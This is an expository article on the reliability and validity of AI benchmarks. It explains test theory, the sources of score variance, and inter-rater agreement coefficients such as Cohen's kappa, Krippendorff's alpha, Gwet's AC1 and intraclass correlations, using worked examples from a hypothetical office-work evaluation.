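# Inter-rater reliability and predictive validity of AI capability benchmarks

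## What do reliability and validity mean for an AI benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run an AI system on the tasks and publish its average score, which readers take as a sign of some ability, such as reasoning or programming. Testers call such an ability a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so people infer it from performance. Reliability is the consistency of a score, or how closely a second measurement of the same system would match the first. Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. A consistent score may still reveal little about the ability that readers care about. Both terms come from psychological and educational testing.

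An evaluation framework combines benchmarks, expert judgements or rubrics (written scoring criteria) to assess what an AI system can do. In a hypothetical framework for office work, twelve systems do the same tasks, such as answering a complaint or reconciling an expense sheet. Raters, who may be people or language models, mark each output as a pass or fail and also grade it from 0 to 4.

### From one task to a claim

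Error can enter at every step in using a benchmark. In the invented framework, one system receives a customer's complaint and writes a reply, and a rater gives the reply a 3. The framework's operators average that 3 with the grades on all the other tasks and get 2.9, and a buyer concludes that the system can handle office correspondence.

It starts with the choice of task. The complaint represents all the letters an office might get, and a different selection would have produced a somewhat different average. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that 12.3% took their tasks only from datasets that happened to be at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good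 result does not predict performance on larger numbers.

A model's answers can also vary from run to run. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and an agent (a model that acts over many steps with software tools) can take a different path each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair tasks. The share of tasks an agent solved in a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Some systems are more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks, of which 42 earned full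 credit every time and six never did.

The rater may be strict or lenient, or may read the rubric unusually. Rater error and run error are easy to confuse because both change the score. *AgentLens* (2026) separates them for a coding benchmark that combines automatic checks with grades from a language model acting as the rater. Over five runs of one agent, the automatic check of whether the agent had finished the job accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall index, so most of the variation came from the agent. However, repeating the run under one scoring set-up cannot show whether other raters would have graded differently.

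Averaging removes some of this noise, since lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make software run faster, the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average between runs, while the overall scores had standard deviations of only 0.6 to 3.9. Averaging helps less on small benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, found that almost 90% of its results varied by less than 1 point between runs, but a benchmark of 100 questions had an average standard deviation of 3.1. An average can also hide failures. A mean grade of 3 can come from a 3 on every task, or from a 4 on three-quarters of them and a 0 on the rest, and an office that cannot tolerate failures would treat those two systems differently.

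The buyer's conclusion takes the longest step, from the graded outputs to letters that nobody has tested.

### Reliability and the true score

Classical test theory, the standard starting point for the subject, writes every score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

The true score means less than its name suggests. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define it as the average that a test taker would get over repetitions of the measurement. It is not the real amount of ability inside the test taker, and a badly conceived test has true scores like any other. Error is the gap between that average and one observed score. When errors have no relation to true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the observed scores, and

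reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Suppose the true average grades of the twelve invented systems have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The variances are 0.16 and 0.04, so reliability is 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.80. If the twelve systems were closer in quality, with true grades that had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same errors would reduce reliability to 0.04 ÷ 0.08 = 0.50. Reliability therefore depends on the group of systems as much as on the benchmark. A figure calculated from a mix of weak and strong systems will overstate how well the benchmark separates the best two.

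The standard deviation of the errors, which testers call the standard error of measurement, is more useful for that purpose. If two of the invented systems have true averages of 3.0 and 2.8, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weaker system scores higher in about 24% of comparisons.

All of this depends on what counts as repeating the measurement, and Lee and Harris insist that no single definition is correct for every purpose. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, lists consistency across raters, across occasions and across editions of a test. For an AI benchmark these become three separate experiments:

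- Other raters grade the same outputs. This measures inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different raters give consistent scores to the same things.
- The same system does the same tasks again. This measures stability over runs.
- The system does different tasks of the same kind. This measures the error from task sampling.

Task sampling is the easiest source of error to forget, because a benchmark's tasks are fixed and the error stays hidden. Traub and Rowley (1991) illustrate it with 199 eighth-grade students who took two mathematics tests designed to be equally hard and to cover the same material. Many students got similar scores on both, but a few improved dramatically from one to the other.

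A study of one source of error doesn't show how large the others are. Five runs of GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 tasks show that its results on those tasks are stable, but not whether it would score similarly on another 50. Lee and Harris describe the same problem in school testing. Coefficient alpha, an index that testers compute from a single sitting, ignores variation between occasions, so it will probably overstate reliability for anyone who wants scores that hold from one day to the next.

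Averaging over more runs reduces only the error caused by variation between runs, and it does so slowly, because that error falls with the square root of the number of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

### Validity and its evidence

The invented framework could be perfectly reliable and still not measure what the office wants. Suppose its rubric gives a 4 to any reply of more than 400 words, a 3 to any of more than 300, and so on down. The raters agree because they only have to count words, and each system always writes at its usual length, whichever letters are chosen. Every repetition produces the same twelve scores. But the scores measure length, so the office cannot learn from them whether the replies are correct. Averaging does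 not help, because every grade has the same fault. As Lee and Harris put it, such systematic bias can diminish validity but does not affect reliability.

Low reliability limits how well scores can predict later outcomes. Suppose a better rubric's true scores predicted exactly how much editing staff would later have to do. With a reliability of 0.50, half of the variance in the observed scores would come from luck on the day of the test, which has no connection with editing months later. The observed scores would therefore correlate less with editing than the true scores do, and the maximum possible correlation falls as reliability falls. But more consistency is not always better. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, warned that high consistency among a test's items may lower its validity. For example, a test made of twenty near-copies of one complaint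 would yield very consistent grades but cover almost nothing of office work.

Their paper also contains the sentence on which most later thinking is based: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The invented office scores might support the inference that a system writes acceptable replies to complaints, but not the inference that it can replace an assistant. Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the meaning of scores and of the actions people base on them. In the 2014 edition of their joint guidance, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME) take the same position and call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

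Borsboom and colleagues hold instead that validity belongs to the instrument, which is valid if the construct causes differences in the scores. This standard is more demanding and presupposes some theory of how the ability produces the answers. The interpretive view can work with weaker evidence, as long as the claim is no broader than the evidence supports.

Cronbach and Meehl distinguished four types of validation. Messick and the *Standards* treat them instead as kinds of evidence that bear on one judgement.

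Content evidence concerns whether the tasks represent the work. For the office framework, someone would list what office staff do, draw tasks systematically from the list and ask experienced staff to look for gaps. Messick names two faults. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out something important, as an office test without spreadsheets would. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores consistently reflect something other than the intended skill, as they do with the word-count rubric. Answer formats can also have this effect. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they studied require a specific output format, which may itself be difficult for a model.

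Structural evidence comes from how the parts of a test relate to each other. If the office framework reports a single score, systems that write good letters should also tend to do well on expense sheets. If they do not, separate scores for the two tasks would describe the systems better.

Convergent evidence is a strong correlation with tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with tests of different abilities. Cronbach and Meehl show how such correlations can put bounds on validity. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the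 relevant share. That share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Because the range is so wide, they wanted testers to state a degree of validity rather than declare a test valid.

Criterion evidence comes from comparing scores with an outcome outside the test. The evidence is concurrent if testers measure the outcome at about the same time and predictive if they measure it later. The test need not resemble the outcome. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. The criterion also needs scrutiny. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. If a test disagreed with that rating, the rating might be wrong rather than the test.

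### What a score supports by itself

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the interpretive view to machine learning. They argue that a benchmark score alone measures, at best, how a model performs on one evaluation dataset and one concretely specified problem. Any further inference has the form M ∧ A → I, where the measurement M supports the inference I only together with additional assumptions A, each of which needs its own evidence. Their scheme applies to the office example as follows.

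| Claim about a system | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|
| It would score about the same on new tasks of this kind | The system's developers did not use the test tasks; the tasks are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| It would score about the same on other office benchmarks | Performance holds up across related tasks, data and scoring rules |
| It can do office work | The tasks capture office work and represent its parts; the scoring reflects good work |
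| It would be useful in this office | The scoring reflects the costs and benefits there; the tasks match the conditions there |

Even the most modest claim in the table can be wrong. Models scored significantly lower on new questions in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, than on the originals, and Bean and colleagues think the original questions had probably leaked into training data.

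Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set using the original method and found that models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images, while their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better, but not claims about how often a model errs at image classification in general. This matters for statements such as "this system can do X", which are about a model's level of performance rather than its rank. Freiesleben and Zezulka also consider their conditions incomplete for broad claims about language models, which need convergent and discriminant evidence too.

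### How often benchmark authors supply evidence

The review by Bean and colleagues is the best available count of how often benchmark papers report evidence of validity and use statistics to compare results. They began with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and an automated screen reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. Of those papers, 53.4% presented some evidence that the benchmark measures what its authors say it measures, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) restates the 53.4% figure, saying that slightly less than half of the benchmarks appeared without any reported validation.

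The 53.4% is a generous count because a paper could qualify on its authors' argument alone, for instance if they suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Criterion evidence is much rarer. The review reports that 31.2% of papers made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but its codebook shows that this includes 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23, about 5%, compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. An example would be comparing a model's marks on medical exam questions with its usefulness to practising doctors.

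The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the shares may have changed since. The percentages also include some rater error. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement.

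## How is agreement on pass-or-fail and graded labels measured?

Bean and colleagues report an agreement coefficient of 0.524 for their own reviewers. Agreement coefficients discount the matches raters would reach by chance. For the same set of labels, one coefficient can be 0.22 and another 0.73 because they use different estimates of chance agreement.

All the measures start from percent agreement, which is the number of outputs that two raters label alike divided by the number they both labelled. If two raters in the invented office framework mark 100 replies as pass or fail and match on 80, percent agreement is 80%. This figure is easy to understand but hard to judge without knowing how often the raters use each label. Two raters who each passed 95% of replies at random would still match on about 90%.

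Percent agreement also depends on which labels raters are given. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) illustrates this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Viewers may disagree about which of the two they see, but they all agree that other animals are absent, so every irrelevant animal on the checklist raises percent agreement. A long rubric of faults that no system commits would have the same effect.

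### Correcting for chance

Most coefficients have the form

coefficient = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 when raters always match, 0 when they match as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often than that. Nobody observes Pe. As Menzner and Leidner stress, it follows from a model of how raters would have labelled the outputs without any real agreement between them, and different coefficients use different models.

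Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement between two raters who use unordered labels. It models chance agreement by assuming that each rater assigns labels at random, but at their own usual rates. Pe is therefore the sum, over all labels, of the proportion of items rater A gives that label times the proportion rater B gives it. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, thinks kappa remains popular partly because statistical software has offered few alternatives.

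Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, as long as every output gets the same number of ratings. Po is the average share of rater pairs that match. For example, if two of three raters pass a reply and the other fails it, one pair in three matches. Fleiss assumed that all raters give each label at the same rate, so Pe is found by squaring each label's share of all ratings and adding the results. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, point out that Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older two-rater coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa.

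Krippendorff's alpha is a ratio of disagreements:

α = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected if chance, rather than the outputs, had determined the ratings. To find De, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, puts all the ratings into one pool and draws pairs from it without replacement. With two raters and two labels the formula reduces to

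α = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the total number of ratings (twice the number of outputs), d is the number of outputs on which the raters differ, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of fails and passes in the pool.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) instead bases AC1 on the assumption that raters usually know the right label and guess only on some unknown portion of the outputs. Gwet estimates how often raters guess from the spread of the labels, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled pass rate. This is 1 if passes and fails are equally common and 0 if every label is the same. Since a guess between pass and fail matches the other rater half the time, Pe is half this estimate, or 2p(1 − p). With K labels, Pe is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the labels, divided by K − 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that Pe can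 never exceed 0.5, even if some of the raters label completely at random.

Weighted kappa and AC2 are the versions of Cohen's kappa and AC1 for ordered grades.

| Coefficient | What counts as chance | Raters | Labels | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater labels at random, at their own rates | Two | Unordered | Analyst drops the output |
| Weighted kappa | As for Cohen's kappa | Two | Ordered | Analyst drops the output |
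| Fleiss' kappa | All raters label at random, at the pooled rates | Two or more, the same number per output | Unordered | Analyst drops the output |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings fall on outputs at random from one pool | Two or more | Any, given a suitable distance | Any output with two ratings counts |
| AC1 | Some ratings are guesses, with all labels equally likely | Two or more | Unordered | Allowed |
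| AC2 | As for AC1 | Two or more | Ordered | Allowed |

Missing ratings are common when busy experts do the rating, and dropping incomplete outputs can make the estimate of agreement inaccurate. Zapf and colleagues deleted ratings at random from simulated data. With half the ratings gone, Fleiss' kappa on the remaining complete items was off by more than 20%, while alpha was off by less than 1%. With five raters, only about 3 items in 100 would still have all five ratings, so kappa would be calculated from very few items. Alpha does not help if the gaps are not random, for example because raters skip the replies they find hardest to judge.

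### The same 80%, two different coefficients

Suppose the two office raters label two batches of 100 replies. Good and bad replies are equally common in the first batch, and most replies in the second are good.

| | Even batch | Mostly-pass batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 40 | 75 |
| Both raters fail | 40 | 5 |
| Only rater A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
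| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In the even batch, each rater passes 50 replies. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. In the mostly-pass batch, each rater passes 85, so chance agreement rises to 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The raters achieve 0.055 of the remaining 0.255, so kappa is 0.055 ÷ 0.255, or about 0.22. Pooling both raters' labels for this batch gives 170 passes and 30 fails, so alpha is 1 − 199 × 20 ÷ 5,100, also about 0.22.

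AC1 rises instead. Its chance term falls from 0.50 to 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, since Gwet treats lopsided labels as a sign that raters are seldom guessing. AC1 is then (0.80 − 0.255) ÷ 0.745, or about 0.73. With two labels, the chance terms of AC1 and Fleiss' kappa always add up to 1, so one falls as the other rises.

### Is the low value a defect of kappa?

The prevalence of a property is the share of outputs that have it, and the fall in kappa at extreme prevalence is known as the kappa paradox. Gwet considers this a plain failure. In one of his tables, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree on 94.4% of the people, yet the pooled-rate coefficient is −0.03.

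He supports this with a model in which raters are equally accurate on positive and negative cases. If two raters each independently label 90% of replies correctly, they will agree 82% of the time, whatever the share of good replies. But kappa is 0.64 if half of the replies are good and 0.39 if 90% are. The raters are equally skilled in both cases, so the drop in kappa would mislead someone who wants to know how skilled they are.

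The defence of kappa starts with the replies that raters fail. In the mostly-pass batch, each rater fails 15 replies, and they agree on only 5 of them. If the office is rating replies to catch bad ones, each rater would send two-thirds of the replies that the other would stop. In Gwet's own table, the raters do not agree on a single negative case. The low coefficients reflect this disagreement, which is hard to see in the high percentages. Kappa also behaves here like reliability in classical test theory, where the same errors lower reliability more when the things being measured hardly differ.

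AC1 also has a weakness, because it can be positive even when raters label independently of each other, as Menzner and Leidner note. Two raters who each passed 85% of replies at random would agree on 74.5% of them and get an AC1 of about 0.66, compared with 0.73 for the real raters in the mostly-pass batch. If the two raters each passed 95% at random, their AC1 would be about 0.90.

Kappa is a fair measure of how well two raters jointly tell good replies from bad ones in a particular batch, but a poor measure of how careful the raters are, which is how people often use it. AC1 does not measure care either, because careful raters and raters who pass everything without checking can both produce lopsided labels. Agreement calculated separately for each label does distinguish them. For fails, this is twice the number of joint fails divided by all the fails the two raters gave. In the mostly-pass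 batch, agreement is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%, for fails and 150 ÷ 170, or 88%, for passes. In the even batch, agreement on fails is 80%. Whether the 33% matters depends on the work. Menzner and Leidner draw a comparison with an aircraft maintenance checklist, where nearly all the boxes should stay empty and confirming that a defect is absent is a real part of the job.

AI researchers handle this problem in opposite ways. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its labels are skewed, and reports percent agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a coefficient that fixes chance agreement at one half. PABAK adds no information, because it is percent agreement on another scale (2 × Po − 1). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same pattern of high overlap and near-zero coefficients among model judges, treated it as a genuine warning,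 and advises reporting both overlap and coefficients. Reporting both is better, because a reader who sees only the favourable coefficient cannot tell that the researchers could have chosen a different one.

The choice of coefficient can greatly change the measured agreement. In *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events and objects in video, a second annotator checked quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". For surgery videos, the paper reports 83% agreement and an AC1 of 0.782. If the decisions had only two possible labels, the corresponding Fleiss' kappa would be between about 0.1 and 0.3.

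Very small samples also complicate the use of kappa. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) had two raters score 14 AI models for satellite data. The raters agreed on 13 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The first value is correct if one rater gave every model the same score. The second cannot be right and should have been reported as undefined. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 or, if the raters used only one score, 0 ÷ 0, which has no value.

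### Grades, near misses and strict raters

On the office framework's scale of 0 to 4, a 3 against a 4 is a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4. Cohen's kappa ignores this. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed weight) ÷ (average weight expected by chance)

Linear weights equal the distance between the two grades, and quadratic weights equal the distance squared, so a gap of four grades counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. According to *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI systems, the quadratic version also estimates the intraclass correlation, a measure for numerical scores. AC2 is a version of AC1 with similar weights. Alpha uses a distance between ratings. In Krippendorff's worked example, four observers rate twelve items on a five-value scale, and 7 of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha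 is 0.74 if the values are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

The choice of weights needs to be justified. The raters of satellite models disagreed most about how easy the models are to obtain and run, but always by one level, and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912. That value is reasonable if a one-level difference matters little, but not if a pass mark falls between the two levels, because the two ratings then give different results.

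Many studies report a correlation instead, which can be perfect when agreement is nil. Suppose rater A grades 100 replies and gives 25 each of the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4. Rater B puts the replies in exactly the same order but is always one grade stricter. The correlation between them is 1.00. They never once give the same grade, and the coefficients are as follows:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
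| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Linear-weighted kappa | 0.33 |
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |

B is as good as A for ranking systems, as long as one of them grades every system. If A grades some systems and B grades the others, the systems B grades will look worse than they are. The choice of rater also makes a large difference when judging how good the replies are. If a 3 is good enough to send, A approves 50 replies and B approves 25.

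*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six model judges with human raters on a four-point scale for legal search and question answering. LLaMA2-70B gave the same grade as the humans only 26% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07, but its rank correlation with them was 0.68, the second highest of the six. Reporting only correlations would have made it look like one of the best judges.

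Comparing alpha with a rank correlation can also show why raters disagree. A constant difference in strictness lowers alpha but does not change the rank correlation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports both measures for its three model judges. The two values were nearly identical, even on a criterion where alpha was only 0.42, and the paper concludes that the judges did not simply differ in strictness. Adjusting for each judge's average would therefore not have resolved the disagreement.

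### Where the cut-offs come from

The best-known scale for kappa comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch offered their scale as a guideline and acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, in which researchers code texts and broadcasts. In his textbook, he advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. AI researchers use both conventions. *RECOM* (2026), a study of automatic metrics for open-ended questions from Reddit, uses 0.80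 as its reliability threshold, and AnyGroundBench uses Landis and Koch's labels to describe its AC1 values.

Landis and Koch's labels for kappa do not carry over to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply them to AC1, because kappa and AC1 values are not comparable. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement in the mostly-pass batch would be "fair" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Raters who each passed 95% of replies without reading them would have "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

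Even for kappa alone, a fixed threshold becomes stricter as the pass rate moves away from 50%. To reach a kappa of 0.80, raters can differ on 10 replies in 100 when half the replies pass, but on only 5 when 85% pass and on fewer than one when 98% pass. Zapf and colleagues therefore advise caution with general cut-offs and warn that values from different studies may not be comparable.

The agreement needed also depends on the stakes. An office that compares two systems on the average of several hundred grades can tolerate a good deal of random disagreement, since much of it will cancel out, but an office that lets one rater decide whether a letter goes out cannot. With a kappa of 0.80, a second rater would still reverse one decision in ten in a batch split evenly between the two labels. It makes more sense to work out how many reversals are acceptable and derive the required agreement from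 that.

### A confidence interval from resampling

A coefficient from 100 outputs is an estimate, and another 100 would give a different value. The bootstrap, a method that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one, shows how different. For the mostly-pass batch it works like this:

1. Draw 100 replies at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some replies will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each reply keeps both its ratings.
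2. Calculate kappa for the new set.
3. Do this 1,000 times and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

The interval for the mostly-pass batch runs from about −0.03 to 0.45, so chance-level agreement cannot be ruled out from these 100 replies. The interval for the even batch is about 0.44 to 0.75. The mostly-pass interval is wider because it depends heavily on the 5 joint fails, and a new sample could easily have 2 or 9.

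Zapf and colleagues tested the method in 81 simulated scenarios with 3 to 10 raters and 50 to 200 items. The bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha. The standard interval formula for Fleiss' kappa did much worse, and they advise against it. They also tried the bootstrap that Krippendorff proposed for alpha, which resamples pairs of values rather than whole items. In their trial with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

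It is better to resample complaints, each with all its replies, than to resample replies one by one. If twelve systems answer the same ambiguous complaint, the raters may disagree about all twelve replies because of that ambiguity. Resampling individual replies would treat this as twelve separate pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. The interval also does not cover the chance that two other raters would agree less, because every resample uses the same two raters.

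### Redundant coefficients and abstentions

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that five common statistics are identical for pass-or-fail labels: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's, for instance, is Pearson's applied to ranks, and replacing two values with two ranks does not change the correlation. Papers that report several coefficients to show that a pass-or-fail result is robust are therefore often reporting the same number several times. The five statistics are no longer identical when there are three or more labels.

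Cohen's kappa can differ from the shared value only if the two raters pass different numbers of outputs. In the original mostly-pass batch, both raters pass 85 replies, and kappa and the shared correlation are both 0.22. If all 20 disagreements had gone the same way, so that rater A passed 95 replies and rater B passed 75, the correlation would be 0.40 and kappa 0.27. A gap between the two figures therefore indicates that one rater is stricter, but it doesn't show which one, because both figures stay the same if A and B swap places. A reader needs the four counts to identify the stricter rater, and Rao and Callison-Burch ask authors to publish them.

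For complete pass-or-fail data, Fleiss' kappa and alpha differ only by a small correction for sample size. In the mostly-pass batch, kappa is 0.216 and alpha is 0.220.

Abstentions make a bigger difference. Evaluators often let a model judge answer "cannot assess", and human raters sometimes give the same answer. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on model judges and found that authors treat these answers differently and almost never present this as a deliberate choice. In their example, a human and a model each judge 100 items and abstain on 20, including 10 on which both abstain.

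| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Judgements used | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out any item with an abstention | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as a fail | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

The three treatments measure different things, so no single one is correct. Leaving the items out shows how well the two judges agree when both give a verdict, which is a poor guide to their agreement on all outputs if they abstain on the difficult ones. Counting an abstention as a fail makes a judge who admits uncertainty look the same as one who firmly rejects the output. The third treatment counts it as agreement when both judges abstain on the same item. The abstention rate belongs next to the coefficient whichever treatment an author picks.

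### What to report

The fullest recent guidance for language research is *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), published at LREC, the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference. It recommends choosing a coefficient that fits the type of label, the number of raters and any gaps in the ratings, and reporting it with a confidence interval. A p-value is a poor substitute because it tests only whether agreement differs from chance, not how precisely agreement was measured. Authors should also describe who the raters were, how they were trained and how common each label was, and should look for patterns in the disagreements, such as one label or group of raters accounting for most of them. Low agreement may mean that the instructions were vague or that the outputs were open to more than one reasonable reading.

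For two raters with complete, unordered labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa only if both raters use the labels at similar rates. In the one-sided version of the mostly-pass batch, kappa is 0.27, while alpha, which pools the two raters' labels, stays at 0.22. James's guide incorrectly calls the two measures mathematically equivalent in this case.

Rao and Callison-Burch also say that authors who use rubrics with many criteria should report whether they pooled all the decisions, averaged the coefficients of the separate criteria, or first reduced each output to a single verdict. Otherwise, high agreement on an easy criterion that applies often can hide low agreement on a hard one that applies rarely. To stop authors from picking the most flattering coefficient, Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main one before seeing the results and publishing at least one alternative.

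James also asks for evidence of validity, such as a comparison with an outside reference, alongside the agreement figures. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests testing whether two model judges both favour whichever answer comes first by swapping the order of the answers and seeing whether the verdicts change.

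## How is consistency measured for numerical scores and many raters?

Kappa and related statistics suit labels, while for numerical grades researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC). Like reliability in classical test theory, the ICC is the variance from real differences between the graded items divided by the total variance. The rest of the variance comes from differences in raters' strictness and from chance, and the ICC falls below 0.5 when this unwanted variance is more than half the total. Many researchers call values above 0.8 or 0.9 good, but Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, think the required value should depend on what the scores are for.

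### Six reliabilities from 24 ratings

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, gave guidelines for choosing among six forms of the ICC. AgreeStat, a website about rater agreement, reproduces a set of ratings from their paper:

| Subject | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
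| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The raters broadly agree on the order, and all four put subject 5 first or joint first. But rater 1's average is three times rater 2's. Three steps separate the sources of variance:

1. Remainder: subtract from each rating what its subject's average and its rater's average would predict. The squares of what is left add up to 15.29. Dividing by the 15 degrees of freedom gives a variance of 1.02.
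2. Subjects: the six subject averages have a variance of 2.81. A quarter of the remainder survives in an average over four raters, so the variance between subjects is 2.81 − 1.02 ÷ 4, or 2.56.
3. Raters: the four rater averages have a variance of 5.41. By the same reasoning, the variance in strictness is 5.41 − 1.02 ÷ 6, or 5.24.

The consistency form of the ICC leaves out differences in rater strictness and equals 2.56 ÷ (2.56 + 1.02), or 0.71. The absolute-agreement form counts those differences as error and equals 2.56 ÷ (2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02), or 0.29. Both figures are for a single rater. Averaging four raters' scores cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises both figures.

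| Form | One rater | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Each subject has its own raters | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Same raters throughout, absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Same raters throughout, consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The figures in the first row would be wrong for these data, because the same four people rated everyone. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three single-rater forms. If the three values nearly match, the raters are about equally strict. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the raters differ in strictness, and a study should report both values.

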